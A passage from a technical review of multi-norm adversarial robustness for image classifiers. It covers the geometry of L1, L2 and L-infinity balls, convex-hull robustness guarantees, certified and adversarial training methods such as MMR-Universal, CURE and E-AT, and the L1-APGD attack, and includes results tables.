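The bracket is smallest, at 0.9421, when s is about 1.28. Raising it to the power 3,072 gives 10^-79.5, and the usual correction for the width of the distribution lowers this to about 10^-81. That is larger than 10^-578, so 10^-578 can't be a correct upper bound.

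The expression exp(−(r − 2d/3)²/d), where r is the L2 radius that matches a cube of radius 1, reproduces every published entry in the table, but r should be squared and the mean should be d/3. The same figures appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019), whose printed bound also has 2/3 in place of 1/3. The authors probably corrected the formula later without recalculating the table. The theorem doesn't depend on the table, and 10^-81 is still negligible.

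### The overlap at the standard budgets

At (8/255, 0.5, 12) the L2 and L1 balls are much smaller than the L-infinity ball, and sizeable parts of them lie inside it.

A random point of the L2 ball of radius 0.5 has a length of nearly 0.5, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. Each coordinate is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.5/√3,072 = 0.0090, so the L-infinity limit of 0.0314 is 3.48 standard deviations from zero. A normal variable exceeds that limit in absolute value with probability 0.00051, so on average 1.55 of the 3,072 coordinates do. The chance that none does is about e^(−1.55), or 21%.

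For the L1 ball of radius 12, the absolute value of a coordinate approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean 12/3,072 = 0.0039. The limit is 8.03 times this mean, so a coordinate exceeds it with probability e^(−8.03), or 0.00033. On average, one coordinate exceeds the limit, and the chance that none does is about e^(−1), or 37%.

By coincidence, this is almost exactly the critical case of a theorem by Sonnleitner and Thäle (2023). Their paper, *A note on critical intersections of classical and Schatten p-balls*, studies the share of an Lp ball that lies inside a cube, a case that earlier work had overlooked. If the cube has the same volume as the ball, or is scaled up from that size by any fixed factor, the share tends to zero as the dimension d grows, because the largest coordinate keeps growing relative to the typical one. *On the volume of the intersection of two L_p^n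 balls*, by Schechtman and Zinn, had bounded how quickly the probability of such large coordinates falls off. For the L1 ball, the cube's radius has to reach ε1 · ln(d)/d, where the share tends to 1/e. With ε1 = 12 and d = 3,072, this critical radius is 0.03137, which matches 8/255 to four significant figures.

Nearly all of the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball. A coordinate's mean square is twice the square of its mean absolute value, which is 0.0039, so a random point of the L1 ball has an L2 norm of about √(2 × 3,072) × 0.0039 = 0.306, well below the L2 ball's radius of 0.5. By a large-deviation formula from Kabluchko and colleagues, around 10^-44 of the L1 ball's volume lies outside the L2 ball.

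The table lists the norms of a typical random point in each ball. For the largest coordinate it uses the median.

| Random point of | L-infinity norm | L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball, 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.004 | 48.2 |
| L2 ball, 0.5 | 8.5/255 | 0.5 | 22.1 |
| L1 ball, 12 | 8.4/255 | 0.306 | 12 |

A fifth of the L2 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball, but almost none of the L-infinity ball lies inside the L2 ball, because points in the L-infinity ball typically have an L2 norm twice the L2 budget.

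These shares are very sensitive to the radius. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, which Maini and colleagues used in place of 8/255, the share of the L2 ball inside the L-infinity ball drops from 21% to less than 7%, and that of the L1 ball drops from 37% to 24%. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 10/255, a difference of two brightness steps, increases the shares to 96% and nearly 90%, which would change whether two norms count as similar under a rule based on how much their balls overlap.

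### Random points and attacks

Volume helps to explain robustness against random noise. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on noise drawn uniformly from norm balls. To sample a point, they drew each coordinate from a density proportional to exp(−|x|^p), divided the resulting vector by its norm, and multiplied it by the radius and by the d-th root of a random number between 0 and 1. Apart from L0 noise, which pushes a few coordinates to 0 or 1, training on noise in one norm also protected networks against noise in the others. Training on L1 noise even protected against L-infinity noise better than training on L-infinity noise did.

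Siedel and colleagues attribute this transfer to overlap between the balls. They drew 1,000 points from each of several 3,072-dimensional balls and compared them with an L2 ball of radius 4. At most radii, either the L1 ball or the L2 ball contained nearly all the points sampled from the other. The L-infinity and L2 balls were more distinct, and over a range of radii they had few points in common.

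But random noise barely harms an ordinary network. In the same study, six kinds of nearly invisible noise raised the CIFAR-10 error of an ordinary DenseNet, a common type of image network, from 5.4% to an average of about 6.3%. One of the six was L1 noise of size 25, while an L1 attack less than a third that size fooled Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary network on every picture.

A network can classify almost all of the ball around a picture correctly and still not be robust on that picture. Suppose the boundary between "ship" and "frog" is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.4 from the picture. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can cross it by moving straight towards it. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3, so its share of the volume is at most (0.3/0.5)^3,072, or less than 10^-681.

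Fawzi and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, random noise must be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d before it often changes the label. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended this to noise from any Lp ball and to classifiers whose boundary is roughly flat near the picture. For a boundary in a typical direction, the factor is of order √d for every p above 1, and √(2d · ln d) for L1. For CIFAR-10, these factors are about 55 and 220, up to a constant. On a linear MNIST classifier and on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, the estimate closely fitted the radius at which 1.5% of random points changed the label, for all the norms tested.

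The factor is larger for L1 because the best L1 attack puts its whole budget on the most sensitive coordinate, while a random point of the L1 ball spreads the budget over thousands. The 37% of the L1 ball that lies inside the L-infinity ball consists of these spread-out points, which are of little use to an L1 attacker. L1 accuracy can therefore be very low after L-infinity training despite the large overlap.

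### What the attacks and the networks did

Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem would describe attacks only if adversarial examples were spread uniformly through the ball. They argue from experiments that real attacks are no more favourable to the defender than uniformly spread ones. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0.031 in L-infinity and 0.83 in L2, and attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

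They first measured the perturbations that the attacks produced. The values for random points in the table below come from the same calculation as before.

| Perturbation | L-infinity norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Random point of the L2 ball | 0.055 | 0.83 |
| L2 attack on an ordinary network | 0.075 | 0.83 |
| L2 attack on an L-infinity-trained network | 0.200 | 0.83 |
| Random point of the L-infinity ball | 0.031 | 0.99 |
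| L-infinity attack on an ordinary network | 0.031 | 1.40 |
| L-infinity attack on an L2-trained network | 0.031 | 1.64 |

The attacks don't behave like random sampling. The L-infinity attacks end up near the corners of the cube, which have an L2 norm of 1.72. After L-infinity training, the L2 attack concentrates its budget much more, and its largest coordinate grows from 0.075 to 0.2. Araujo and colleagues think this is because the attack moves to the part of the L2 ball that L-infinity training leaves unprotected.

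The 2019 version also reports that none of the perturbations from either attack fell inside the other norm's ball. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single coordinate above 0.031 puts a perturbation outside the L-infinity ball, and a random point of the L2 ball has about 118 such coordinates. The important question is whether the perturbations outside the ball succeed.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity attack, 0.031 | L2 attack, 0.83 |
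|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| L2 | 85% | 37% | 52% |
| Both, the more damaging attack each time | 80% | 37% | 50% |
| Both, one attack at random | 80% | 40% | 55% |

In Araujo and colleagues' experiments, L-infinity training raised accuracy under L2 attack from 0% to 37%, which is 71% of the 52% that L2 training achieved. This contradicts their conclusion that the L2 robustness of an L-infinity-trained network is "almost null". Every L2 perturbation lay outside the L-infinity ball, so all of the 37% is robustness beyond the region that the training covered. Projected gradient descent alone may overestimate robust accuracy, but the 37% and the 52% both come from that attack.

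The claim rests instead on a different L2 attack, by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Against an ordinary network, 70% of the examples it found were inside both balls. After L-infinity training this fell to 29%, and the other 71% were in the L2 ball only. In the 2019 version, accuracy under this attack was 0% after L-infinity training, after L2 training, and after training on both, so the result can't be evidence of a weakness specific to L-infinity training. The paper gives a maximum radius only for its bounded attacks, so the Carlini and Wagner attack could probably exceed 0.83, and an attack without a limit can fool any network. The 2020 version leaves the results for this attack out of its accuracy table.

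The results of training on both norms partly support the paper's practical advice. When trained with one attack chosen at random, the network reached 55% accuracy in L2, more than with L2 training alone. Its L-infinity accuracy was 40%, three points below that of the network trained only on L-infinity, and it lost five points on unaltered pictures.

The larger L2 budget also appears to change which kind of training carries over better. In Croce and Hein's tests at an L2 budget of 0.5, L-infinity training reached 87% of the L2 specialists' accuracy, while L2 training reached only 57% of the L-infinity specialists'. At 0.83, L2 training carries over better, reaching 86% of the specialists' accuracy compared with 71% for L-infinity training. The two studies used different networks and attacks, so the radius may not account for the whole difference, but the direction of the change fits the geometry.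 A larger L2 ball is harder for an L-infinity-trained network to withstand, and a network that is robust throughout the larger ball is guaranteed to be robust to L-infinity perturbations up to 3.8/255 instead of 2.3/255.

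## The convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls

A classifier that withstands every perturbation in both the L1 ball and the L-infinity ball also withstands L2 perturbations up to some radius, which Croce and Hein (2019) derived. At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, this radius is 0.22 for an arbitrary classifier and 0.61 for a linear one. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, so the guarantee covers it for linear classifiers, but neural networks have to be tested experimentally at that budget.

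### The largest L2 ball inside the union

A perturbation escapes the two guarantees only if it lies outside both balls. Its largest coordinate must then exceed ε∞, and its absolute changes must add up to more than ε1. The shortest way to reach both limits is to change one coordinate by ε∞ and spread the remaining ε1 − ε∞ evenly over the other d − 1 coordinates. By Hölder's inequality, an even spread has the smallest Euclidean length for a given sum. The length of this perturbation is the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the union:

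r_union = √( ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

The formula holds when neither ball contains the other. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and an L1 radius of 12, it gives √(0.00098 + 0.04665) = 0.218. The L1 guarantee alone gives 0.217. The L-infinity guarantee adds less than 1%, because a perturbation can leave the L-infinity ball by pushing a single coordinate just over the limit.

### Why the hull matters for a linear classifier

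The convex hull of the two balls is the smallest convex set that contains both. It consists of all mixtures β·a + (1 − β)·b, where a is in the L1 ball, b is in the L-infinity ball and β is between 0 and 1. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, so if both balls lie on the correct side, the whole hull does too, and the classifier is robust on it.

In the plane, the L-infinity ball of radius 1 is a square and the L1 ball of radius 1.5 is a diamond. The diamond's tips stick out of the middle of the square's sides, leaving a notch between each tip and the corners on either side. The largest disc that fits inside the union touches these notches and has radius 1.12. The convex hull fills the notches, so the largest disc inside it has radius 1.34.

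To find this radius in any dimension, we can write a flat boundary as w·δ = 1, where w is a list of weights. On the L1 ball, the largest value of w·δ is ε1 times the largest |wᵢ|. On the L-infinity ball, it is ε∞ times the sum of all |wᵢ|. If the boundary cuts neither ball, both values are at most 1, so each |wᵢ| is at most 1/ε1 and their sum is at most 1/ε∞.

The boundary's Euclidean distance from the unaltered picture is 1/‖w‖₂, so the closest boundary is the one with the longest w. The way to make w longest is to set as many weights as possible to the maximum of 1/ε1. The limit on the sum leaves room for k of them, where k is ε1/ε∞ rounded down, plus one smaller weight of α/ε1, where α is the fraction lost in rounding. This gives the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the hull:

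r_hull = ε1 / √(k + α²)

Croce and Hein prove the same result by examining the faces of the hull. Their version covers every p above 1 and replaces the square root with (k + α^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The sum k + α² is never more than 1/4 below k + α, which is ε1/ε∞. When ε1 is many times larger than ε∞, the difference hardly matters, and the radius becomes the geometric mean of the two budgets:

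r_hull ≈ ε1 / √(ε1/ε∞) = √(ε1 · ε∞)

The same approximation follows from comparing how much each attack can lower a linear classifier's score. The L1 attack can lower it by ε1‖w‖∞, the L-infinity attack by ε∞‖w‖₁ and the L2 attack by ε2‖w‖₂. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so ‖w‖₂ ≤ √(‖w‖∞ · ‖w‖₁). If ε2 is at most √(ε1 · ε∞), the L2 attack can never lower the score more than the stronger of the other two can.

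For fixed ε1 and ε∞, the hull radius doesn't depend on the number of coordinates d, while the union radius shrinks as d grows. The ratio of the hull radius to the union radius is greatest when ε1/ε∞ is √d, reaching about 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10. If the budgets are scaled with resolution to allow the same visible changes, the comparison between ε2 and √(ε1 · ε∞) still holds, because both grow in proportion to √d.

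### When L2 is a separate demand

| Dataset | Budget triple | Union radius | Hull radius | L2 budget as a share of the hull radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | (8/255, 0.5, 12) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | (2/255, 0.5, 12) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 163% |
| CIFAR-10 | (8/255, 1.5, 12) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 244% |
| MNIST | (0.3, 1.5, 12) | 0.51 | 1.90 | 79% |
| MNIST | (0.3, 2, 10) | 0.46 | 1.74 | 115% |
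| ImageNet | (4/255, 2, 255) | 0.66 | 2.00 | 100% |

For MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and an L1 budget of 10, the geometric mean of the two budgets is 1.73 and the exact formula gives 1.74. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein (2022) report 0.6178, slightly more than the 0.614 their formula gives. The ImageNet L1 and L-infinity budgets multiply to 4, so their geometric mean is 2, which equals the L2 budget.

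The L2 budget exceeds the union radius in every row, so robustness in L1 and L-infinity never guarantees L2 robustness for an arbitrary classifier. For a linear classifier, it does in three of the six rows. These include the first MNIST triple used by Maini and colleagues but not their second, which makes L2 robustness a separate requirement. L2 robustness is also a separate requirement for a linear classifier under both CIFAR-10 triples in *S2O*, although each differs from the standard triple in only one budget.

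When the L1, L2 and L∞ balls have equal volume and d is large, the L2 ball lies inside the convex hull of the other two. The largest L2 ball that fits in the hull has radius about √(d/e) · ε∞, and the L2 budget is √(2/π), or 80%, of that radius. The share is almost the same at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets.

Even when the L2 budget exceeds the hull radius, L2 attacks are the most damaging only for some classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to m coordinates and ignores the rest. An L2 attack does more damage than an L1 attack if m is above (ε1/ε2)², and more than an L-infinity attack if m is below (ε2/ε∞)². On MNIST with budgets (ε∞, ε2, ε1) = (0.3, 2, 10), the L2 attack is the most damaging when m is between 25 and 44 of the 784 pixels. On CIFAR-10 at (8/255, 1.5, 12), the range is 64 to 2,286 coordinates. At (8/255, 0.5, 12), the L2 attack is never the most damaging,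 because m would have to be both above 576 and below 254.

### MMR-Universal: certificates for every norm from two

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible pictures into regions with flat sides and is linear within each region. The hull argument is therefore exact for any perturbation that stays inside one region.

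Croce and Hein used this to derive a certificate. For each picture, they calculate the distance to each side of its region and to each flat boundary where another class would overtake the correct one. Let ρ1 be the smallest of these distances in L1 and ρ∞ the smallest in L-infinity. None of these surfaces cuts the L1 ball of radius ρ1 or the L-infinity ball of radius ρ∞, so none cuts their convex hull. If the network labels the picture correctly, no L2 perturbation smaller than about √(ρ1 · ρ∞) can change the label.

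Their training method, MMR-Universal, is designed to make both distances large. For each nearby surface, it adds a penalty to the loss, max(0, 1 − distance/γ), which falls to zero once the surface is at the target distance γ. L1 and L-infinity distances have separate penalties and targets, and L2 distances have no penalty. The method penalises many of the closest region sides in order to move whole groups of surfaces at once. The number of sides penalised starts at 20% of the number of hidden units in the network and falls to 5% during training.

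Croce and Hein also used the formula to set the L1 budget for their tests. They took the L-infinity and L2 budgets from earlier work and chose ε1 so that √(ε1 · ε∞) was slightly larger than ε2. The table gives the budgets and the certified union error, which is the share of 1,000 test pictures for which two existing verification methods could not prove the label safe in all three balls.

| Dataset | Budget triple | Hull radius | MMR-Universal | Best other method |
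|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | (0.1, 0.3, 1) | 0.316 | 20.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | (0.1, 0.3, 1) | 0.316 | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| German traffic signs | (4/255, 0.2, 3) | 0.217 | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | (2/255, 0.1, 2) | 0.125 | 64.6% | 98.0% |

Most of the ten other training methods were at or near 100%. L2 was the easiest norm to certify for MMR-Universal on all four datasets, even though the training never used it. On CIFAR-10, the certified error was 53.6% in L2, 63.4% in L1 and 63.8% in L-infinity. The verification methods handled L2 directly, without the hull formula, so this is an independent check of the idea, though the researchers who proposed it chose the budgets to suit it.

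Training for certificates made the CIFAR-10 network less accurate. It got 47.0% of unaltered pictures wrong, twice the 23.3% of an ordinary network with the same design. A network with a certified error of 100% can still resist attacks. On MNIST, one such network lost only 4.8% of pictures to actual attacks, fewer than the 12.4% that MMR-Universal lost. The large gap in the MNIST row therefore reflects a difference in what the verification methods could prove.

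### Certified training since MMR-Universal

Later methods give much stronger certificates. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduced a family of training methods called CURE. These build on interval bound propagation, which takes a box of possible inputs and computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network. Every input in the box is classified correctly if the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound. The bounds become very loose for large boxes, so CURE first finds an adversarial example and then propagates only a small box around it. This makes the training loss an approximation, and a separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, produces the final certificates.

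CURE does this for L2 and L-infinity and combines the two losses, for example by using the larger one for each picture. Its full version adds two steps. One trains the network to have similar margins between classes under both kinds of perturbation, for pictures that are already certified. The other mixes into the certified training update the part of an ordinary update that points in the same direction. On CIFAR-10 at (8/255, 0.5, 1), these steps raised certified union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6% and then to 26.3%. A version that starts from an L-infinity-trained network reached 29.3%.

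| Dataset | Budget triple | L-infinity training | L2 training | Best CURE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | (0.1, 0.5, 1) | 94.9% | 2.6% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | (0.3, 1, 2) | 38.5% | 0.0% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | 60.3% | 5.8% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | (8/255, 0.5, 1) | 3.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) | 14.8% | 2.4% | 30.4% |

The figures are certified union accuracies. The smaller MNIST triple allows a direct comparison with MMR-Universal, because the L-infinity and L1 budgets are the same and CURE's L2 budget is larger. Certified union error fell from 20.8% to 2.5%. L-infinity training alone now gives an error of 5.1%, whereas the L-infinity-trained MNIST networks in the 2019 comparison all had an error of 100%. Much of the apparent failure to transfer between norms in 2019 came from the networks and verifiers of the time. The comparison on CIFAR-10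 is less clear, because CURE's L1 budget of 0.5 is a quarter of MMR-Universal's.

The choice of budgets also affects whether CIFAR-10 appears to need multi-norm training. The best CURE method gains 0.9 points over L-infinity training at budgets of (2/255, 0.25, 0.5) and 25.8 points at (8/255, 0.5, 1). Jiang and colleagues took both sets of budgets from earlier work. The gain also depends on the dataset, since on CIFAR-100 it is 15.6 points at the smaller budgets.

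CURE's budgets reverse the roles of L1 and L2. The L2 budget is 1.3 to 4 times the hull radius in these rows, so robustness in L1 and L-infinity would not imply robustness in L2, even for a linear classifier. The L1 budget is only twice the L2 budget, so against a linear classifier with equal weights on m coordinates, an L1 attack would do more damage than an L2 attack only if m were below 4. On CIFAR-10, every CURE network had a higher certified accuracy in L1 than in L2, although none was trained on L1. On MNIST at the larger budgets, L1 was the hardest norm, and the best network's certified accuracy was 71.5% in L1 against 85.9% in L2. Jiang and colleagues left L1 out of training because its bounds are looser, its computations slower and its verification tools less mature.

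They also counted how often attacks in one norm stayed inside the other norm's ball. On an ordinary MNIST network with budgets of 0.1 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, 99% of the L2 perturbations fell outside the L-infinity ball. Croce and Hein had used the same L-infinity budget but an L2 budget of 0.3, and found all the L2 perturbations inside. The networks differed, but the larger L2 budget probably explains most of the reversal, because lengthening a perturbation without changing its direction enlarges its coordinates proportionally.

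Randomized smoothing, another way to obtain certificates, adds random noise to a picture many times and outputs the most frequent label. The type of noise determines which norm the guarantee covers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) combined certificates from different noise distributions and trained with a new distribution, which increased the average certified radius in both L1 and L2. These guarantees hold only with high probability, and Jiang and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for practical use.

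### E-AT: adversarial training without L2

Croce and Hein (2022) applied the hull argument to ordinary adversarial training, which scales to much larger networks. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), attacks each batch of training pictures in either L1 or L-infinity, never in L2. It chooses the norm at random, with a higher probability for the one in which the network currently makes more errors. They propose it only for budgets where the hull radius exceeds ε2.

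They compared it with four methods that use all three norms:

- SAT picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.
- AVG runs all three attacks and trains on all the results.
- MAX runs all three attacks and trains on the most damaging result.
- MSD runs a single attack that tries a step in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

AVG and MAX come from Tramèr and Boneh, and MSD from Maini and colleagues. Each method fine-tuned the same L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs (passes through the training data) at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets. The results are averages over five runs.

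| Method | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| AVG | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

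E-AT matches the union accuracy of MAX and MSD, within the variation between runs, using a third to a half as much compute. Its L2 accuracy of 68.1% is as good as that of methods that train on L2 attacks, and close to the 68.7% of networks trained from scratch on L2 attacks alone.

A simpler version of E-AT picks L1 or L-infinity with equal probability, so it differs from SAT only in leaving out L2. It matched SAT's 68.0% in L2 and scored about one point higher in each of the other norms and in the union. At these budgets, the third of SAT's training that uses L2 attacks appears to be wasted.

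The L2 column is the relevant test of the hull argument here, and union accuracy is a weak one. Every fine-tuned network scores over 20 points higher in L2 than in L-infinity, so its L2 accuracy could fall a long way without changing union accuracy much.

Three epochs of E-AT were enough only because the network was already robust in one norm. When applied to an ordinary network, E-AT reached a union accuracy of 29.8% and cut accuracy on unaltered images from 94.4% to 66.6%. It raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% on a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained for L-infinity robustness with extra data. That network's L2 accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.2%, while its L-infinity accuracy fell by 11.3 points.

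On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy in the union from 0.0% to 21.7%, compared with 19.4% for SAT. The best result, 26.7%, came from XCiT-S, which, like DeiT-S, is a small vision transformer. Croce and Hein also fine-tuned the same networks for one epoch in a single norm, which shows how much of the L2 accuracy each norm contributes. The table gives accuracy at an L2 radius of 2.

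| L-infinity-trained network | Before | Fine-tuned in L1 | Fine-tuned in L2 | E-AT (L1 and L-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 37.6% | 41.5% | 41.1% |
| DeiT-S | 40.1% | 42.9% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| XCiT-S | 45.3% | 47.1% | 51.4% | 51.3% |

E-AT comes within half a point of direct L2 training on all three networks, while L1 training alone falls 3 to 4 points short. Combining the two extreme norms therefore provides L2 robustness that L1 training doesn't, as the hull argument predicts. The ImageNet budgets make this a strict test because the hull radius leaves no margin above the L2 budget.

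### How far the linear argument holds for networks

E-AT does not force a network to be linear across balls of this size. In principle, a nonlinear classifier's boundary could follow the outline of the union exactly. The classifier would then be robust in L1 and L-infinity but still fail in L2 just beyond 0.22. Croce and Hein conjecture that real networks behave roughly as the hull formula predicts, and several experiments are relevant to this conjecture.

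The most direct test fine-tunes the L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 with pairs of L-infinity and L1 budgets whose product is constant, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The hull radius is 0.61 for every pair, but the union radius ranges from 0.12 to 0.43. If the union determined L2 robustness, the networks should differ considerably in L2 accuracy. Their accuracies were similar at every L2 radius tested, apart from small drops that matched lower accuracy on unaltered images. However, all the networks started from the same model, which already scored 59.8% at an L2 radius of 0.5, so part of the similarity may be inherited.

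The training records of MAX and MSD are consistent with the hull argument. Both methods can select L2 whenever it does the most damage, but at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets they almost never did. They selected L-infinity most often and L1 about a third or a quarter as often.

Tramèr and Boneh tested the hull with an affine attack, which adds an L1 perturbation scaled by β to an L-infinity perturbation scaled by 1 − β and can produce any point in the hull. They proved that this attack has no advantage over the union of the two balls if the classifier is linear. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with MAX at budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 7.84 in L1, accuracy was 61.1% against the union and 58.0% against the affine attack. The network therefore classified at least 31 of the 1,000 test pictures correctly under both separate attacks but not under the affine attack, so it was slightly less robust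 on the hull than on the union, although they regard the result as agreeing with the linear prediction. They also describe an artificial classification task in which a nonlinear classifier can be robust on the union but no classifier can be robust against the affine attack.

On MNIST, with budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1, the L2 budget exceeds the hull radius of about 1.7. Croce and Hein had therefore expected a shortfall in L2. E-AT trained from scratch averaged 56.4% L2 accuracy, compared with 65.7% for SAT and 70.7% for L2 training. Its union accuracy was 50.6%, against 53.9% for SAT. The result fits the formula but doesn't establish it, since E-AT's L2 accuracy varied by about 4 points between runs and MNIST is prone to gradient masking.

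They then raised the training budgets to 0.33 and 14, which increases the hull radius to 2.16, and used E-AT to fine-tune a network first trained in L2. After five epochs it averaged 65.9% in L2 and 56.2% in the union, better than SAT. However, the network was already robust in L2 before fine-tuning, so this shows only that E-AT can preserve that robustness. When they trained from scratch at the larger budgets, union accuracy got worse, possibly because the task had become too hard to learn. Raising the L1 and L-infinity budgets until the hull covers the L2 ball is therefore not always a practical substitute for training on L2.

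## The L1 ball inside the range of valid pixels

Every coordinate of a picture must stay between 0 and 1, which restricts an L1 attacker more than the norm bound alone does. With a budget of 12, the attacker can switch 12 coordinates from one end of the range to the other but cannot spend all 12 units on a single coordinate. The attacker can therefore use only the part of the L1 ball that lies inside the box of valid pictures. Several early L1 attacks searched this set poorly, so their results made L1 robustness look much easier to achieve than it is.

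### What the box changes

The tips of the L1 ball of radius 12 change one coordinate by 12, so they lie far outside the box. The longest perturbation that remains changes 12 coordinates by 1 each and has a Euclidean length of √12, or about 3.46. The box has little effect on the usual L2 and L-infinity balls. Every coordinate can move by at least 0.5 in one direction, so an attacker can still use a whole L2 budget of 0.5 on a single coordinate. The guarantees that carry over between the standard budgets also stay the same, because the extreme perturbations that determine them never change a coordinate by more than 0.5.

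The box changes the best L1 attack. Without the box, if the loss is roughly linear, the attacker should put the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest slope. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out the best step inside the box. The attacker pushes the steepest coordinate as far as the box allows in the direction that raises the loss, moves on to the next steepest, and stops when the changes add up to the budget of 12.

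How many coordinates this takes depends on how much room each one has. A coordinate with value x has room 1 − x if the loss rises as it gets brighter, and room x if the loss rises as it gets darker. Croce and Hein assume that pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1, which makes the room uniform too. Let z₁, z₂, … be the room in the steepest coordinates and k the number of coordinates changed. The attacker needs more than m coordinates exactly when the first m have less than 12 units of room in total, so the average of k is

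E[k] = Σ P(z₁ + … + z_m < 12), summed over m from 0 to d − 1

Each of the 13 terms from m = 0 to m = 12 equals 1, because 12 numbers below 1 cannot add up to 12. Each of the next 12 terms is at least a half, because the distribution of the sum of m such numbers is symmetric around m/2, which is at most 12 for these terms. The average is so at least 19, and the full sum gives 24.67, slightly more than twice the budget. In a picture with only black and white pixels, the attacker would change exactly 12 coordinates. In both cases the best step changes less than 1% of the 3,072 coordinates.

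The hull radius of 0.61 also stays the same for such a black and white picture. The flat boundary that attains it gives equal weight to about 382 coordinates, so changing one coordinate by 12 units would do no more damage than changing 12 coordinates by one unit each.

### The exact projection and L1-APGD

The L1 attacks of Maini and colleagues and of Tramèr and Boneh (SLIDE) projected the perturbation onto the L1 ball after each step and then clipped the result to the box, which wastes budget. Suppose the budget is 1.5 and a step would brighten three black coordinates by 3, 0.9 and 0.2. The nearest point of the L1 ball is (1.5, 0, 0), and clipping it to the box leaves (1, 0, 0), with a third of the budget unused. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (1, 0.5, 0), which uses the whole budget.

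The exact projection finds that point by reducing the size of every proposed change by the same amount λ, setting negative results to zero and cutting off anything beyond the box. The right λ makes the changes add up to the budget, and in the example it is 0.4. Croce and Hein showed that finding λ takes little more than sorting the coordinates, so the exact projection takes about as much computation as projecting onto the L1 ball alone. They proved that the older method's perturbation never has a larger L1 norm than the exact projection's. In simulations where each step changed fewer than 50 coordinates, the older method produced points deep inside the ball. SLIDE changes only the 1% of coordinates with the steepest gradients in each step, or 31 on CIFAR-10, so it could not easily reach large parts of the permitted set.

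Their attack, L1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adapts the number of coordinates it changes. It starts with a fifth of all coordinates and later limits each step to two-thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far. By the end, the average number of coordinates is around twice the budget, close to the theoretical value. On two networks, 25 steps of this attack were more effective than 100 steps of the earlier ones. A stronger version takes the first 30% of its steps in a ball with three times the permitted radius, the next 30% in one with twice the permitted radius, and the last 40% in the permitted ball.

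Croce and Hein combined L1-APGD with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients, to form L1-AutoAttack. L1-APGD's performance depends on its implementation. *AttackBench* (2024) scores attacks by how close they come to the best result of all the attacks tested. The original L1-APGD scored 83% to 96% on several networks, while the version in another library, ART, scored 12% to 37%.

### How far the L1 figures fell

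Croce and Hein ran L1-AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and compared the results with published ones. The results in the SLIDE column come from ten restarts per image.

| Network | Trained in | Reported at 12 | SLIDE at 12 | L1-AutoAttack at 12 | L1-AutoAttack at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | All three norms | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% | 60.3% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | All three norms | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 58.2% |
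| Kim and colleagues, retrained | L-infinity | 81.2% | 19.9% | 15.1% | 30.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | L-infinity | 59.6% | 13.9% | 7.6% | 21.0% |

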